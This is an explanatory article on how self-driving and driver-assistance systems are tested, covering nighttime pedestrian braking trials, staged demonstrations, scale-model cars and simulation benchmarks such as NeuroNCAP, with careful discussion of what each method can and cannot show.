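In tests it publicised in January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, changed the dummy's clothes. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing its path.

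The dummy wore plain black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips. The strips were placed to make human movement recognisable, like the markings on road workers' clothing. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. The cars used low beams with every combination of clothing and lighting, and also used high beams only when the dummy wore plain black and there was no road lighting.

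The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. With the dummy in black and no road lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% on high beams but did not slow on low beams, while the Mazda slowed by 68% on high beams and 30% on low beams. Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips under any lighting. The Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket, according to Planetizen's *Auto braking tech doesn't register reflective clothing* (2025).

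This is good evidence that a dummy in standard clothes can give false confidence. IIHS normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" night rating with a dummy dressed that way, as Carrier Management (2025) reports. The CR-V also failed to slow for the dummy in black when using its low beams, so clothing was not the only problem. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection software too brittle, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

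A real road worker might be hit less often than a dummy with stiff arms, because reflective strips move differently on a person, but nobody tested this. Crash records still suggest that the weakness at night is real. Pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

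### Child dummies and painted walls on video

Public demonstrations have caused more argument than laboratory tests. In 2022 the software executive Dan O'Dowd and his campaign group, the Dawn Project, released a video of a Tesla repeatedly hitting a child-sized dummy in a lane of cones on a track. They claimed that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a human supervisor, would run over children. Tesla called the video misleading and demanded its removal. Critics questioned whether the software was switched on and whether the lane of cones was a fair setting. Some Tesla owners filmed their own cars stopping for dummies.

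In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a foam wall with a picture of the road ahead on it. The Tesla went through the wall, while a car with lidar stopped. Rober presented this as a weakness of relying on cameras. Critics objected that he had used Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, instead of Full Self-Driving, and that Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the impact. When another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving, an older Model Y failed to recognise the wall, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped.

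A single well-documented collision is enough to disprove a claim that a system always stops, but it cannot show how often the system fails or whether it would have hit a real child. For such a run to be informative, the demonstrator would have to publish the software version, the speed and the pedal inputs, and show that the system was active until the car should have braked. Running the same car against a standard dummy would also help show whether the homemade prop was the problem. The painted wall is a reasonable test of whether a car can measure depth, but drivers almost never meet one, so failing it is weak evidence of danger in ordinary traffic.

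### Staged school buses in Austin

Using real objects in a staged scene avoids the problem of an unrealistic prop. Waymo and the school district in Austin, Texas, tried this after Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. By early December 2025, the district had footage of at least 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

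Waymo had already updated its software, but the district counted five more violations after the company's letter of 5 November. It asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, and Waymo refused. In early December the district offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), Waymo confirmed that they had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles that month for a software update.

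The violations continued. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car passed a bus on 12 January 2026 while the bus was picking up pupils with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. Education Week (2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation on 23 January, by which time the district had documented 23 incidents.

This sequence does not prove that the staged recordings were useless. Waymo said only that it was reviewing what it had learned, and software trained on the recordings may not have reached the cars by 12 January. But the recordings may have addressed the wrong problem. In some of the earlier incidents, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on, which suggests they had detected it but wrongly treated the way as clear. More recordings of flashing lights would not necessarily correct that mistake. The network may instead need examples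 of complete stops, with children boarding, other traffic waiting and the stop arms folding away before any vehicle moves.

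## What can small radio-controlled cars show?

High-speed tests with full-size cars are dangerous even when the target is soft. A radio-controlled car a tenth of the size can hit a wall and be put back on the track. Unlike a simulated car, it has a real camera, a real motor and real delays between sensing something and reacting to it.

Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AutoRally* that developing and testing a full-size vehicle can cost up to $1 million. They argued that no company was prepared to test at the limits of performance, where damage or injury is very likely. They also thought simulation alone was too unreliable for predicting how a vehicle would drive at those limits.

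### Three model cars and their purposes

AutoRally, built at Georgia Tech, is the largest of the three best-known designs. It is a 1:5 scale truck about 1 m long that weighs almost 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. Its designers wanted to study skids, loose surfaces and the moments just before a collision, so they expected it to crash. The onboard computer sits in an aluminium box designed to withstand an impact of 10 g (ten times the acceleration of gravity). Its mounts give way at 8 g, so in a bad rollover the box comes off before it breaks.

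The Donkey Car is much simpler. According to Goldfain and colleagues, the original 1:16 version cost about $200 in 2018, weighed 2 kg and took two hours to build. Its makers designed it for hobby races. The user drives it around a track while it records camera images and the steering and throttle commands, then trains a network to copy those commands. The free software includes a simulated version of the car, which has made the Donkey Car popular with researchers who compare simulation with reality.

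F1TENTH is a 1:10 racing car with lidar, cameras and a more powerful computer. It cost about $3,600 in 2018 and is now called RoboRacer (*Advancing Autonomous Racing*, 2025). *F1/10* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) describes how universities use it to teach and study mapping, planning, control and communication between cars. In one scenario, the central island of a roundabout hides the other traffic, so the cars send each other their positions by radio. A mistake there does far less harm with model cars than with real ones.

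Model cars are also useful for training, because a network can learn to recover from its own errors without endangering anyone. Liivak (2020), in *Sample-efficient Online Learning in a Physical Environment*, had a network and a human share the driving of a radio-controlled car. He recorded what the human would have done in the positions the car got into, added those examples to the training data and retrained the network. This on-policy training worked better than imitation alone, and the final network averaged five laps without human help.

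### Early comparisons with simulation

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a Donkey Car to check whether a simulator predicts real failures. They copied an 11 m indoor track into the simulator and matched the virtual camera to the real one. They then tested three network designs in 642 one-lap runs at up to 1.4 m/s.

In most runs, the camera images were degraded with effects such as blur, fog or darkness. The severity of the outcome was the same in simulation and reality for 58% of these test conditions. Where it differed, the real car usually did worse. It left the track without recovering in 191 of 285 runs, compared with 152 of 285 in simulation.

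In the other runs, Stocco and colleagues added a faint pattern to the images, calculated to push the steering in one direction. The car failed in 32 of 36 runs in simulation and 22 of 36 in reality. The researchers suggest that noise in real images partly masked the pattern. The simulator therefore overestimated how often deliberate attacks cause failures, although it had underestimated this for bad images.

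Individual tests that succeeded in simulation also sometimes failed on the real car. This happened in 25 of the 86 simulated successes that the researchers compared. They could have caught 21 of those 25 failures by repeating only about half of the 86 tests on the real car, choosing the ones in which the network had been least certain of its steering in simulation.

In normal driving, the distributions of the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the real world, but the cars' paths differed. Comparing only the steering commands would have missed this. Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, so some of the differences may come from the networks instead of the simulator.

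### One car, four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) avoided this problem by testing the same driving software in pure simulation (software-in-the-loop), vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and ordinary real runs.

Their car was based on the Donkey Car, with an added depth sensor with a 5 m range. Four infrared cameras tracked its position to within a millimetre. In the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality runs, the simulator used that position to render the scene from the car's viewpoint. In mixed reality, only the obstacles were simulated. They ran the driving software on the same nearby computer in every mode to keep delays comparable.

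The researchers tested two systems. The end-to-end policy was a network that steered from camera images. It learned from 50 laps in a small robotics laboratory, which gave nearly 180,000 training examples after they added mirror images. The modular system used the depth sensor. It grouped nearby points into obstacles without a neural network, planned a path around them and followed it.

In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood in plain view on straight stretches of the laboratory track. In the harder scenario, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The third scenario used a different track in a larger, more cluttered room that the network had never seen. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

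| Scenario and system | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
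| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the harder scenario, simulation made the end-to-end policy look worse than it was in real runs and the modular system look better. A developer choosing between them on the simulated results would have picked the modular system, which failed half its real runs.

The vehicle-in-the-loop runs help explain the false alarm. The end-to-end policy still failed every time with real wheels and a real motor, so simulated physics was not the main cause. It stopped failing in mixed reality, where it received real camera images with only the obstacles drawn in. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the fully simulated obstacle scenes scored 0.21 against real images, and the mixed-reality scenes scored 0.93. The network had been trained on real images and performed poorly on simulated images of the same room.

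In the unfamiliar room, however, the real car covered only 37% of the track on average before failing, while the simulated car always finished. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator did not reproduce enough of the change in surroundings to disrupt the network. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it is a little odd that simulated images disrupted the network in a familiar room but not in a new one. The new track's simpler bends may also have helped the simulated car.

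### Finding the modular system's fault

The modular system's failures could have come from its perception, its planning or the car's physical response. To separate these causes, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the true obstacle positions from the tracking cameras. They then repeated the harder scenario eight times each in reality and in simulation.

The car completed all 16 runs. Since the planner, motor and tyres were the same as before, the four earlier real-world failures must have depended on the perception data sent to the planner. Lambertenghi and colleagues say the obstacles had appeared too late in the sensor data. In simulation, the depth data were clean enough that the problem did not show up.

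The simulated and real paths also became more alike once the planner had the true positions. The Fréchet distance between them fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This distance is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

This experiment locates the fault, but there may be more than one way to fix it. A planner that slowed down before blind bends might have coped with the late detections, even without better perception. The method also needs a system with separate parts, so it can't be used on the end-to-end policy, which has no list of obstacles to replace with a correct one.

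### Steering and braking errors

The researchers also sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars to measure the actuation gap. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. The simulated car turned too tightly, by 0.81 m (45%) on the left and 0.16 m (14%) on the right. Subtracting these errors gives a simulated radius of 0.98 m on both sides, so the simulator did not reproduce the real car's tighter right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed the error because the real car did the turning.

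Using a real vehicle in the loop improved the speed and deceleration figures, but it did worse than simulation on stopping distance, which matters most in an emergency. The real car stopped in 18 cm on average. The simulated car needed 2 cm less, while the vehicle-in-the-loop car needed 5 cm more, even though it had real brakes. The researchers did not identify the cause, but a small delay in the test equipment could account for the difference, because at its average approach speed of about 0.4 m/s a car covers 5 cm in roughly an eighth of a second.

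In three-second throttle tests, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, yet its reported average speed was 70% lower. These figures cannot both describe the same stretch of driving, so neither reliably measures the simulator's error.

Mixed reality also had errors, because the inserted images of obstacles did not always line up with the positions of real ones. The overlap was good for a single obstacle 40 cm away, but fell to 29% for two obstacles 160 cm away, near the edges of the view. This may matter little at walking pace, but a faster car has to react to distant objects.

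### How much can a few runs prove?

The samples are tiny, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the end-to-end policy's results in the harder scenario. If the policy were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, and five of its ten runs failed, all five failures would be in simulation only once in 252 times. On the same assumption, the modular system's four failures would all be among its eight real runs about 4% of the time. In the unfamiliar room, where three of six runs failed, all three failures would be in real runs 5% of the time.

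The evidence favouring mixed reality over vehicle-in-the-loop testing is weaker for the modular system. The car failed four times in mixed reality and twice in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, but if the true failure rates were the same, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 30% of the time. Mixed reality and real driving each produced four failures in eight runs, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%, so it does not show that the two rates were equal. It is more persuasive that the car hit the same obstacle in both mixed reality and real driving.

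The researchers drove the real car at least five times in each laboratory scenario and continued until it had succeeded at least four times. The modular system needed eight runs, four of which failed. Stopping on a success makes a system look slightly better than it is, so the true failure rate may be a little above half.

Repeating these runs a thousand times would make the percentages precise but not show whether they apply to other cars. The study used one vehicle, one simulator and one version of each driving system, and the obstacles never moved. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. The study is good evidence that a simulator can be wrong in both directions, but a carmaker cannot use it to estimate how often that happens.

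### What does not shrink with the car

A model car at 10 km/h is not equivalent to a full-size car at 10 km/h. Ship designers deal with a similar problem using the Froude number, v²/(gL), where v is speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and L is length. If a car and the bend it takes are scaled down in the same proportion, a model with the same Froude number as the full-size car needs the same tyre grip relative to its weight.

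AutoRally has a top speed of 25 m/s and is about 1 m long, so its Froude number is 25² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 64. A car five times as long has the same Froude number at 25 × √5 ≈ 56 m/s, or about 200 km/h. Multiplying the speed by five would give 450 km/h, which is far too high. By the same rule, the 1:16 Donkey Car in the study by Stocco and colleagues drove at 1.4 m/s, which corresponds to 1.4 × √16 = 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h, in a full-size car, so the results are about slow driving.

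Matching the Froude number does not make the tyre forces realistic. Grip also depends on the rubber, its temperature, the load and the texture of the surface, and a pebble that barely affects a full-size tyre can throw a small car off course. Model cars are also too heavy for their size. A 1,500 kg car shrunk to a tenth in every direction would weigh 1.5 kg, but an F1TENTH car weighs 4.5 kg. Batteries and computers don't get lighter in proportion, and the suspension and weight distribution may also differ from a real car's.

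Delays cause another mismatch, because everything happens faster at small scale. In the earlier example of a child stepping out from behind parked cars, a car travelling at 60 km/h had 1.37 seconds to react and stopped just in time with a delay of 0.4 seconds. A 1:10 version with the same Froude number drives at 19 km/h and has only 0.43 seconds. Its delay must shrink to 0.13 seconds to reproduce the original situation. If the delay stays at 0.4 seconds, the model car will hit the dummy.

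In *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) measured how delay affects a 1:10-scale Donkey Car. They trained a network on laps driven at about 2 m/s, then made it wait before sending each steering command. It could still drive at that speed with total computing delays of 24 and 49 milliseconds, but not with 74 or more. In 74 milliseconds the car travels 15 cm, about a fifth of the width of the track. They reduced the problem by training networks to predict the command that would be right by the time it took effect.

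They also found that a network can fail because the car drives too slowly in the test. They trained some networks on laps driven at about 0.7 m/s and others on laps driven at about 1.1 m/s, then counted wall collisions over ten laps.

| Network | Collisions at slow speed | Collisions at fast speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, trained slow | 0 | 10 |
| Single image, trained fast | 16 | 2 |
| Three images, trained slow | 0 | 20 |
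| Three images, trained fast | 19 | 8 |

A driver at higher speed has to start turning earlier to allow for delays and momentum. The networks trained on fast laps learned to turn early, so when the car drove slowly, they turned too soon and hit the inside wall. A cautious low-speed test can therefore cause a false alarm. This may well apply to full-size cars too, since Tampuu and colleagues had previously tested steering networks on rural roads at only 50% to 80% of the human driver's speed. They expect this to be less of a problem for networks that output a planned path, because the best path changes less with speed than the steering commands do, but they did not test this.

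Camera geometry can scale well, because an object a tenth of the size at a tenth of the distance fills the same part of the image, but measurement errors do not shrink with the scene. A depth error of 4 cm on a 1:10 car corresponds to 40 cm on a full-size one. The depth sensor in the 2025 comparison had a range of 5 m, equivalent to only 50 m for a full-size car. Indoor tracks also lack rain, low sun and oncoming headlights.

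Traffic is the hardest thing to reproduce. O'Kelly and colleagues suggest using a fleet of model cars controlled by a model of real traffic, which would be a cheap way to stage many conflicts. The result would depend on the traffic model as well as the cars. People could steer the other cars instead, but they may take risks that real drivers would not, because a crash wouldn't harm them.

Software developed on a model car can be useful on a full-size one. O'Kelly and colleagues describe a prototype at the University of Modena that used F1TENTH software to leave a parking lot, drive through roundabouts and avoid obstacles. Engineers had to add support for six cameras and a different lidar, and later replaced the underlying software framework with one that kept time more reliably. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that physical runs with model cars do not by themselves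 establish that test results apply to full-size vehicles.

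## How does a simulator produce a dangerous situation?

A simulator can surround the ego vehicle with traffic, which is hard to do with model cars. The simulator repeats a short loop, often ten or more times per simulated second. Developers can build the simulated world by hand, replay a recorded drive, reconstruct a 3D scene from a recording, or have a network generate the sensor data.

### One turn of the loop

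In an invented example of a motorway cut-in, the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a van travelling at 22 m/s (79 km/h) pulls into its lane from the next one, 16 m ahead. The gap closes at 8 m/s, so the time to collision is two seconds.

The simulator starts from a world state, which lists each object's position, heading and speed. It uses this state to generate the data that the ego vehicle's sensors would record. The driving system processes the data and plans a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration commands. A vehicle model then calculates where those commands take the car over the next tenth of a second, while the simulator moves the van and the other traffic. If the ego vehicle hasn't reacted yet, it advances 3 m and the van 2.2 m, which leaves a gap of 15.2 m. The loop then repeats from the new state.

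The outcome depends on how many turns pass before the driving system responds. If it starts braking after half a second, a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s² is enough to avoid the van. After one second it needs 4 m/s², and after one and a half seconds it needs 8 m/s², which is near the limit for braking on a dry road.

The vehicle model can be very simple. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, used one that treats the car as a bicycle with a single front wheel and a single rear wheel. For a car at position (x, y) with heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ, acceleration a and distance L between its axles, the model is

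dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ, dv/dt = a.

The tyres in this model never slip. At 30 m/s, with axles 2.8 m apart, turning the front wheels by 5° gives a sideways acceleration of (v²/L) tan δ ≈ 28 m/s², or nearly 3g. Ordinary tyres can provide about 1g at best. Unless engineers limit the steering, the simulated car can dodge the van with a swerve that would make a real car skid. At 10 m/s the same steering gives only about 3 m/s², so the model is less misleading at town speeds.

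### Hand-built worlds

CARLA, an open-source simulator released in 2017, works much like a video game. Artists build roads, buildings and vehicles as 3D models, and the developer writes a script for the traffic. The graphics engine calculates which surface each camera pixel shows and how the light falls on it. To simulate lidar, it traces each laser beam in a straight line to the first surface it hits. The engine also outputs the exact position of every object, so people don't have to label the data by hand.

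For the cut-in, the script makes the van pull out when the ego vehicle is 16 m behind. The developer can repeat the run exactly, or change only the gap, the van's colour or the height of the sun.

The weakness is a lack of realism. Ljungbergh and colleagues point out that it is hard to make the images look real and to build enough models to match the variety of the real world. The van may be one of a few in the library, with clean paint and no spray behind its wheels. Its lane change may follow a smooth curve, whereas a real driver might drift, hesitate and then swerve. A network trained on real images can also fail because of the graphics, as the end-to-end policy on the model car did.

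A hand-built world at least responds to what the car does. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, combines real recordings with scenes made in CARLA. The researchers could run two end-to-end planners in a closed loop only in CARLA, where they found a trade-off between making progress through the roadworks and driving safely. Replaying a recording cannot show this trade-off, because it fixes how far the car gets.

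### Replayed drives

Replay starts with a real drive, usually stored as a map and the tracks of all the road users. The developer puts new software in charge of the ego vehicle or alters a track, for example by making a van pull out earlier, and the simulator plays back the other tracks. This needs little computing power, and the other traffic moves as it did on the real road.

The simulator outputs a list of objects and their positions, which is enough to test the planning part of a modular system. An end-to-end policy needs images, and recorded images are correct only while the simulated car follows the path of the car that recorded them. Software can correct for small departures from that path by estimating the depth of each pixel and redrawing the scene from the new viewpoint. comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, has trained networks in a simulator that does this.

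A more basic problem is that the other drivers repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. Suppose the human driver in the recording avoided the van by changing lanes, and a car 25 m behind carried on at 30 m/s. The new software instead keeps the ego vehicle in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s² until it matches the van's speed. About four seconds after the braking starts, the replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind. A real driver would very probably have slowed down, so this crash is a false alarm.

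Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, conclude that replay greatly overstates how aggressive other drivers are, because replayed vehicles keep to their recorded routes whatever the ego vehicle does. The problem grows as the ego vehicle departs from what the original driver did, so replay is least reliable for testing quite different behaviour, which is often what the developer wants to test.

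### Simulated drivers that react

The simplest way to make traffic react is to give each driver a rule. The Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used rule for following the car ahead, sets a driver's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap s\* depends on a minimum distance s₀, a following time T, the maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. On an empty road the driver speeds up towards v₀, and when the gap is too small the last term makes them brake.

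The rule can make other drivers too forgiving. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 22 m/s, cuts in 16 m ahead of a simulated driver doing 30 m/s. With typical values (v₀ = 33 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2 m/s²), the desired gap is 132 m and the formula gives a deceleration of about 68 m/s², roughly seven times gravity. A simulator would cap this at what brakes can do, but the driver would still brake at that limit with no reaction time. The reckless cut-in then causes no collision, which gives the developer false confidence. Montali and colleagues also describe such rule-based drivers as overly accommodating.

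A learned driver model is meant to behave more like people. A network receives the map and the recent movements of everyone in the scene, and calculates how likely each possible next movement is. The simulator uses these probabilities to draw a movement at random for each road user, advances the scene one step and runs the network again. Because the input includes the ego vehicle's latest position, the other drivers can respond to it. The random draws also mean that runs with the same starting scene can develop differently, so the van pulls out in some and waits in others.

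### Scoring how realistic the drivers are

Waymo set up the Open Sim Agents Challenge to compare such driver models. An entrant receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users. The models of the ego vehicle's driver and of the other traffic must work independently, apart from reacting to the same scene, so that the traffic model could also run with new driving software.

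Each scene has only one real future, so the challenge measures how likely that future is under the simulations. To score a car's speed, for example, the evaluation program sorts the simulated speeds into bins. If a quarter of them fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, the likelihood at that moment is 0.25. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1.

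The 2023 version did this for nine measurements. Four described motion, three described distances and collisions between road users, and two described where road users were relative to the edge of the road. The final score was a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road each counted double. Montali and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Simulated drivers | Score |
|---|---|
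| Random positions | 0.155 |
| Everyone keeps their speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Prediction network, new plan ten times a second | 0.338 |
| Same network, new plan twice a second | 0.575 |
| Best entry | 0.645 |
| Copy of the actual recording | 0.722 |

Even a perfect copy scores only 0.722 because the program ignores the exact timing of each movement, so as not to penalise a driver who brakes realistically but a little earlier or later. The prediction network was trained on recordings, without closed-loop training, and it scored worse when it planned more often, plausibly because of the compounding errors described earlier. But planning less often means a simulated driver may take up to half a second longer to react to a cut-in.

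Waymo has since changed the measurements in *Sim Agents*, which now include driving through red lights, so later scores are not comparable with those from 2023. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a long-established rule-based traffic simulator, below the best learned models. Waymo's *Challenges* lists no formal competition for 2026, but researchers can still submit results to the leaderboards.

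A high realism score does not mean that simulated drivers are good at avoiding crashes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a network trained on 52 days of human driving with drivers that had learned mainly by practising among copies of themselves. The network trained on human driving got the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-taught drivers, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

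The score is also weak evidence about dangerous situations. The recordings contain few close calls, and some entrants designed their methods to avoid collisions, although real drivers sometimes crash. Montali and colleagues warn that discarding simulated futures that contain a crash can hide crashes caused by the ego vehicle. No new road user can enter a scene once the simulation has started. A driver model could therefore top the leaderboard without producing a child who steps out from behind a parked car.

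### Reconstructing a recorded scene

Neural reconstruction creates a simulated world from a recorded drive, so developers don't have to build one by hand. They supply the camera images, the camera's position for each image and usually the tracks of the other vehicles. Training then produces a 3D scene that reproduces the recorded images and can be viewed from new positions.

In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network gives the colour and opacity of any point in space. Gaussian splatting instead fills the scene with a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Both calculate a pixel by following a line from the camera into the scene and adding up the colours along it:

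pixel colour = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ),

where cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th point or blob on the line. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. The computer adjusts the scene until the calculated pixels match the recorded ones. Some methods also learn how lidar beams spread and which ones fail to return, so they can produce lidar data for new viewpoints.

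Software can represent each vehicle as a separate object and move it. To stage the cut-in, the developer can take a recorded drive in which the van stayed in its lane and move the van to 16 m in front of the ego vehicle. The van and the road still look much as they did to the real cameras.

The equation also helps explain where this method fails. Training only checks the sums along lines that the cameras recorded. Many different scenes can produce the same sums, and those scenes may look different from other positions. If the ego vehicle swerves into the next lane, it sees the road from several metres outside the recorded path, and the image may contain blur, holes or floating fragments. The van may also look wrong if the cameras never saw its back doors properly, and its old shadow may remain on the road as part of the background.

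Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, show how much checking this takes. They reconstructed 53 ordinary urban scenes, at about an hour each, and moved parked or passing cars into the ego vehicle's path. They skipped cars that the cameras had not captured from the necessary angles and used another network to repair the images. Even so, only 188 of the 259 scenarios they selected passed the checks, some of which a person had to do by eye. SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, detected the moved car 99.5% of the time at 5 to 15 m but 71.8% at 25 to 35 m, although distant cars are also harder to detect in real images.

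### NeuroNCAP's staged crashes

Ljungbergh and colleagues used reconstruction to create a public crash-avoidance test modelled on Euro NCAP. They took 14 urban drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings. In each scenario they removed all the moving road users, then put one back on a collision course. If the ego vehicle kept its speed and steering, it would crash after about four seconds.

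The target either stood in the ego vehicle's lane, came towards it head-on or crossed from the side. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the target's position, angle and speed. Avoiding the crash earned 5 points. Otherwise the score was

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ),

where vᵢ is the relative speed at impact and vᵣ is what it would have been without any reaction. In the motorway example vᵣ is 8 m/s, so hitting the van at a relative speed of 2 m/s would earn 3 points.

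The researchers tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners from 2023. Both could also run with a correction step that shifts the planned path away from objects the network has detected. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that used the same detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead.

| Planner | Score | All crashes | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
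| UniAD, network alone | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, network alone | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 69.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

UniAD's network drove into the stationary car in 87.8% of runs, while the braking rule, using UniAD's detections, led to a collision in only 9.6%. The network had usually detected the car but still planned a path through it. The correction step helped, but it sometimes moved points on the path to the wrong side and steered the vehicle into the stationary car.

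Flawed images could also explain the result, so the researchers compared detection on real and reconstructed versions of the original drives. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on the real images and 0.489 on the reconstructed ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. Poor image quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least for UniAD. It could still affect planning, because the planner receives more information than a list of detected objects.

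NeuroNCAP has no pedestrian targets, because its reconstructions cannot handle bodies that change shape. It also leaves out rain, tyre friction and delays in the vehicle's response, and the target never reacts. Ljungbergh and colleagues present the test as a minimum requirement, so a good score would not show that a planner is safe.

### Newer results on the same test

Later planners have done better, though progress has been uneven. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) tested a planner built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 2.25 and crashed in 59.4% of runs, better than UniAD but worse than VAD did with its correction step in 2024.

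Theocharous and colleagues gave two planners extra training on 100 of their reconstructed near-collisions, mixed with ordinary driving. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers instead generated scenes aimed at the weaknesses of each planner. Both teams then measured crashes on NeuroNCAP:

| Planner | Study | Crashes before | Crashes after |
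|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| SparseDrive | *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* | 37.5% | 19.2% |

UniAD's starting figure is close to the 68.7% from 2024, which suggests the test is repeatable. But SparseDrive starts at 52.7% in one study and 28.0% in the other. The two set-ups must have differed, so only the changes within each study are informative.

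UniAD's small improvement could easily be chance. With 2,000 runs per version, a difference of 1.5 percentage points is about one standard error, even if every run counts as independent. SparseDrive's improvement is far too large to be chance. But Theocharous and colleagues kept the version from the second of five rounds of training because closed-loop performance peaked there. If they used NeuroNCAP itself to choose it, the 28.2% makes that version look somewhat better than it is.

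Open-loop results, measured on recorded input, again conflicted with closed-loop ones. The extra training cut the average error in UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead from 16.8 m to 2.0 m, but UniAD crashed almost as often as before. SparseDrive's error rose from 2.0 m to 2.4 m, yet it crashed about half as often as before.

### Generating the world with a network

A world model is a generative network that predicts the next sensor data from earlier data and the car's movement. It has learned what roads, weather and traffic look like from a large amount of video, so it can generate events that nobody recorded, such as a van with a mattress on its roof cutting in front of the car during a snowstorm.

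In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can enter driving actions to change the ego vehicle's route, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also edit the scene layout, which sets the roads, traffic lights and other road users, and use text to change the weather or time of day or to describe an entirely new scene.

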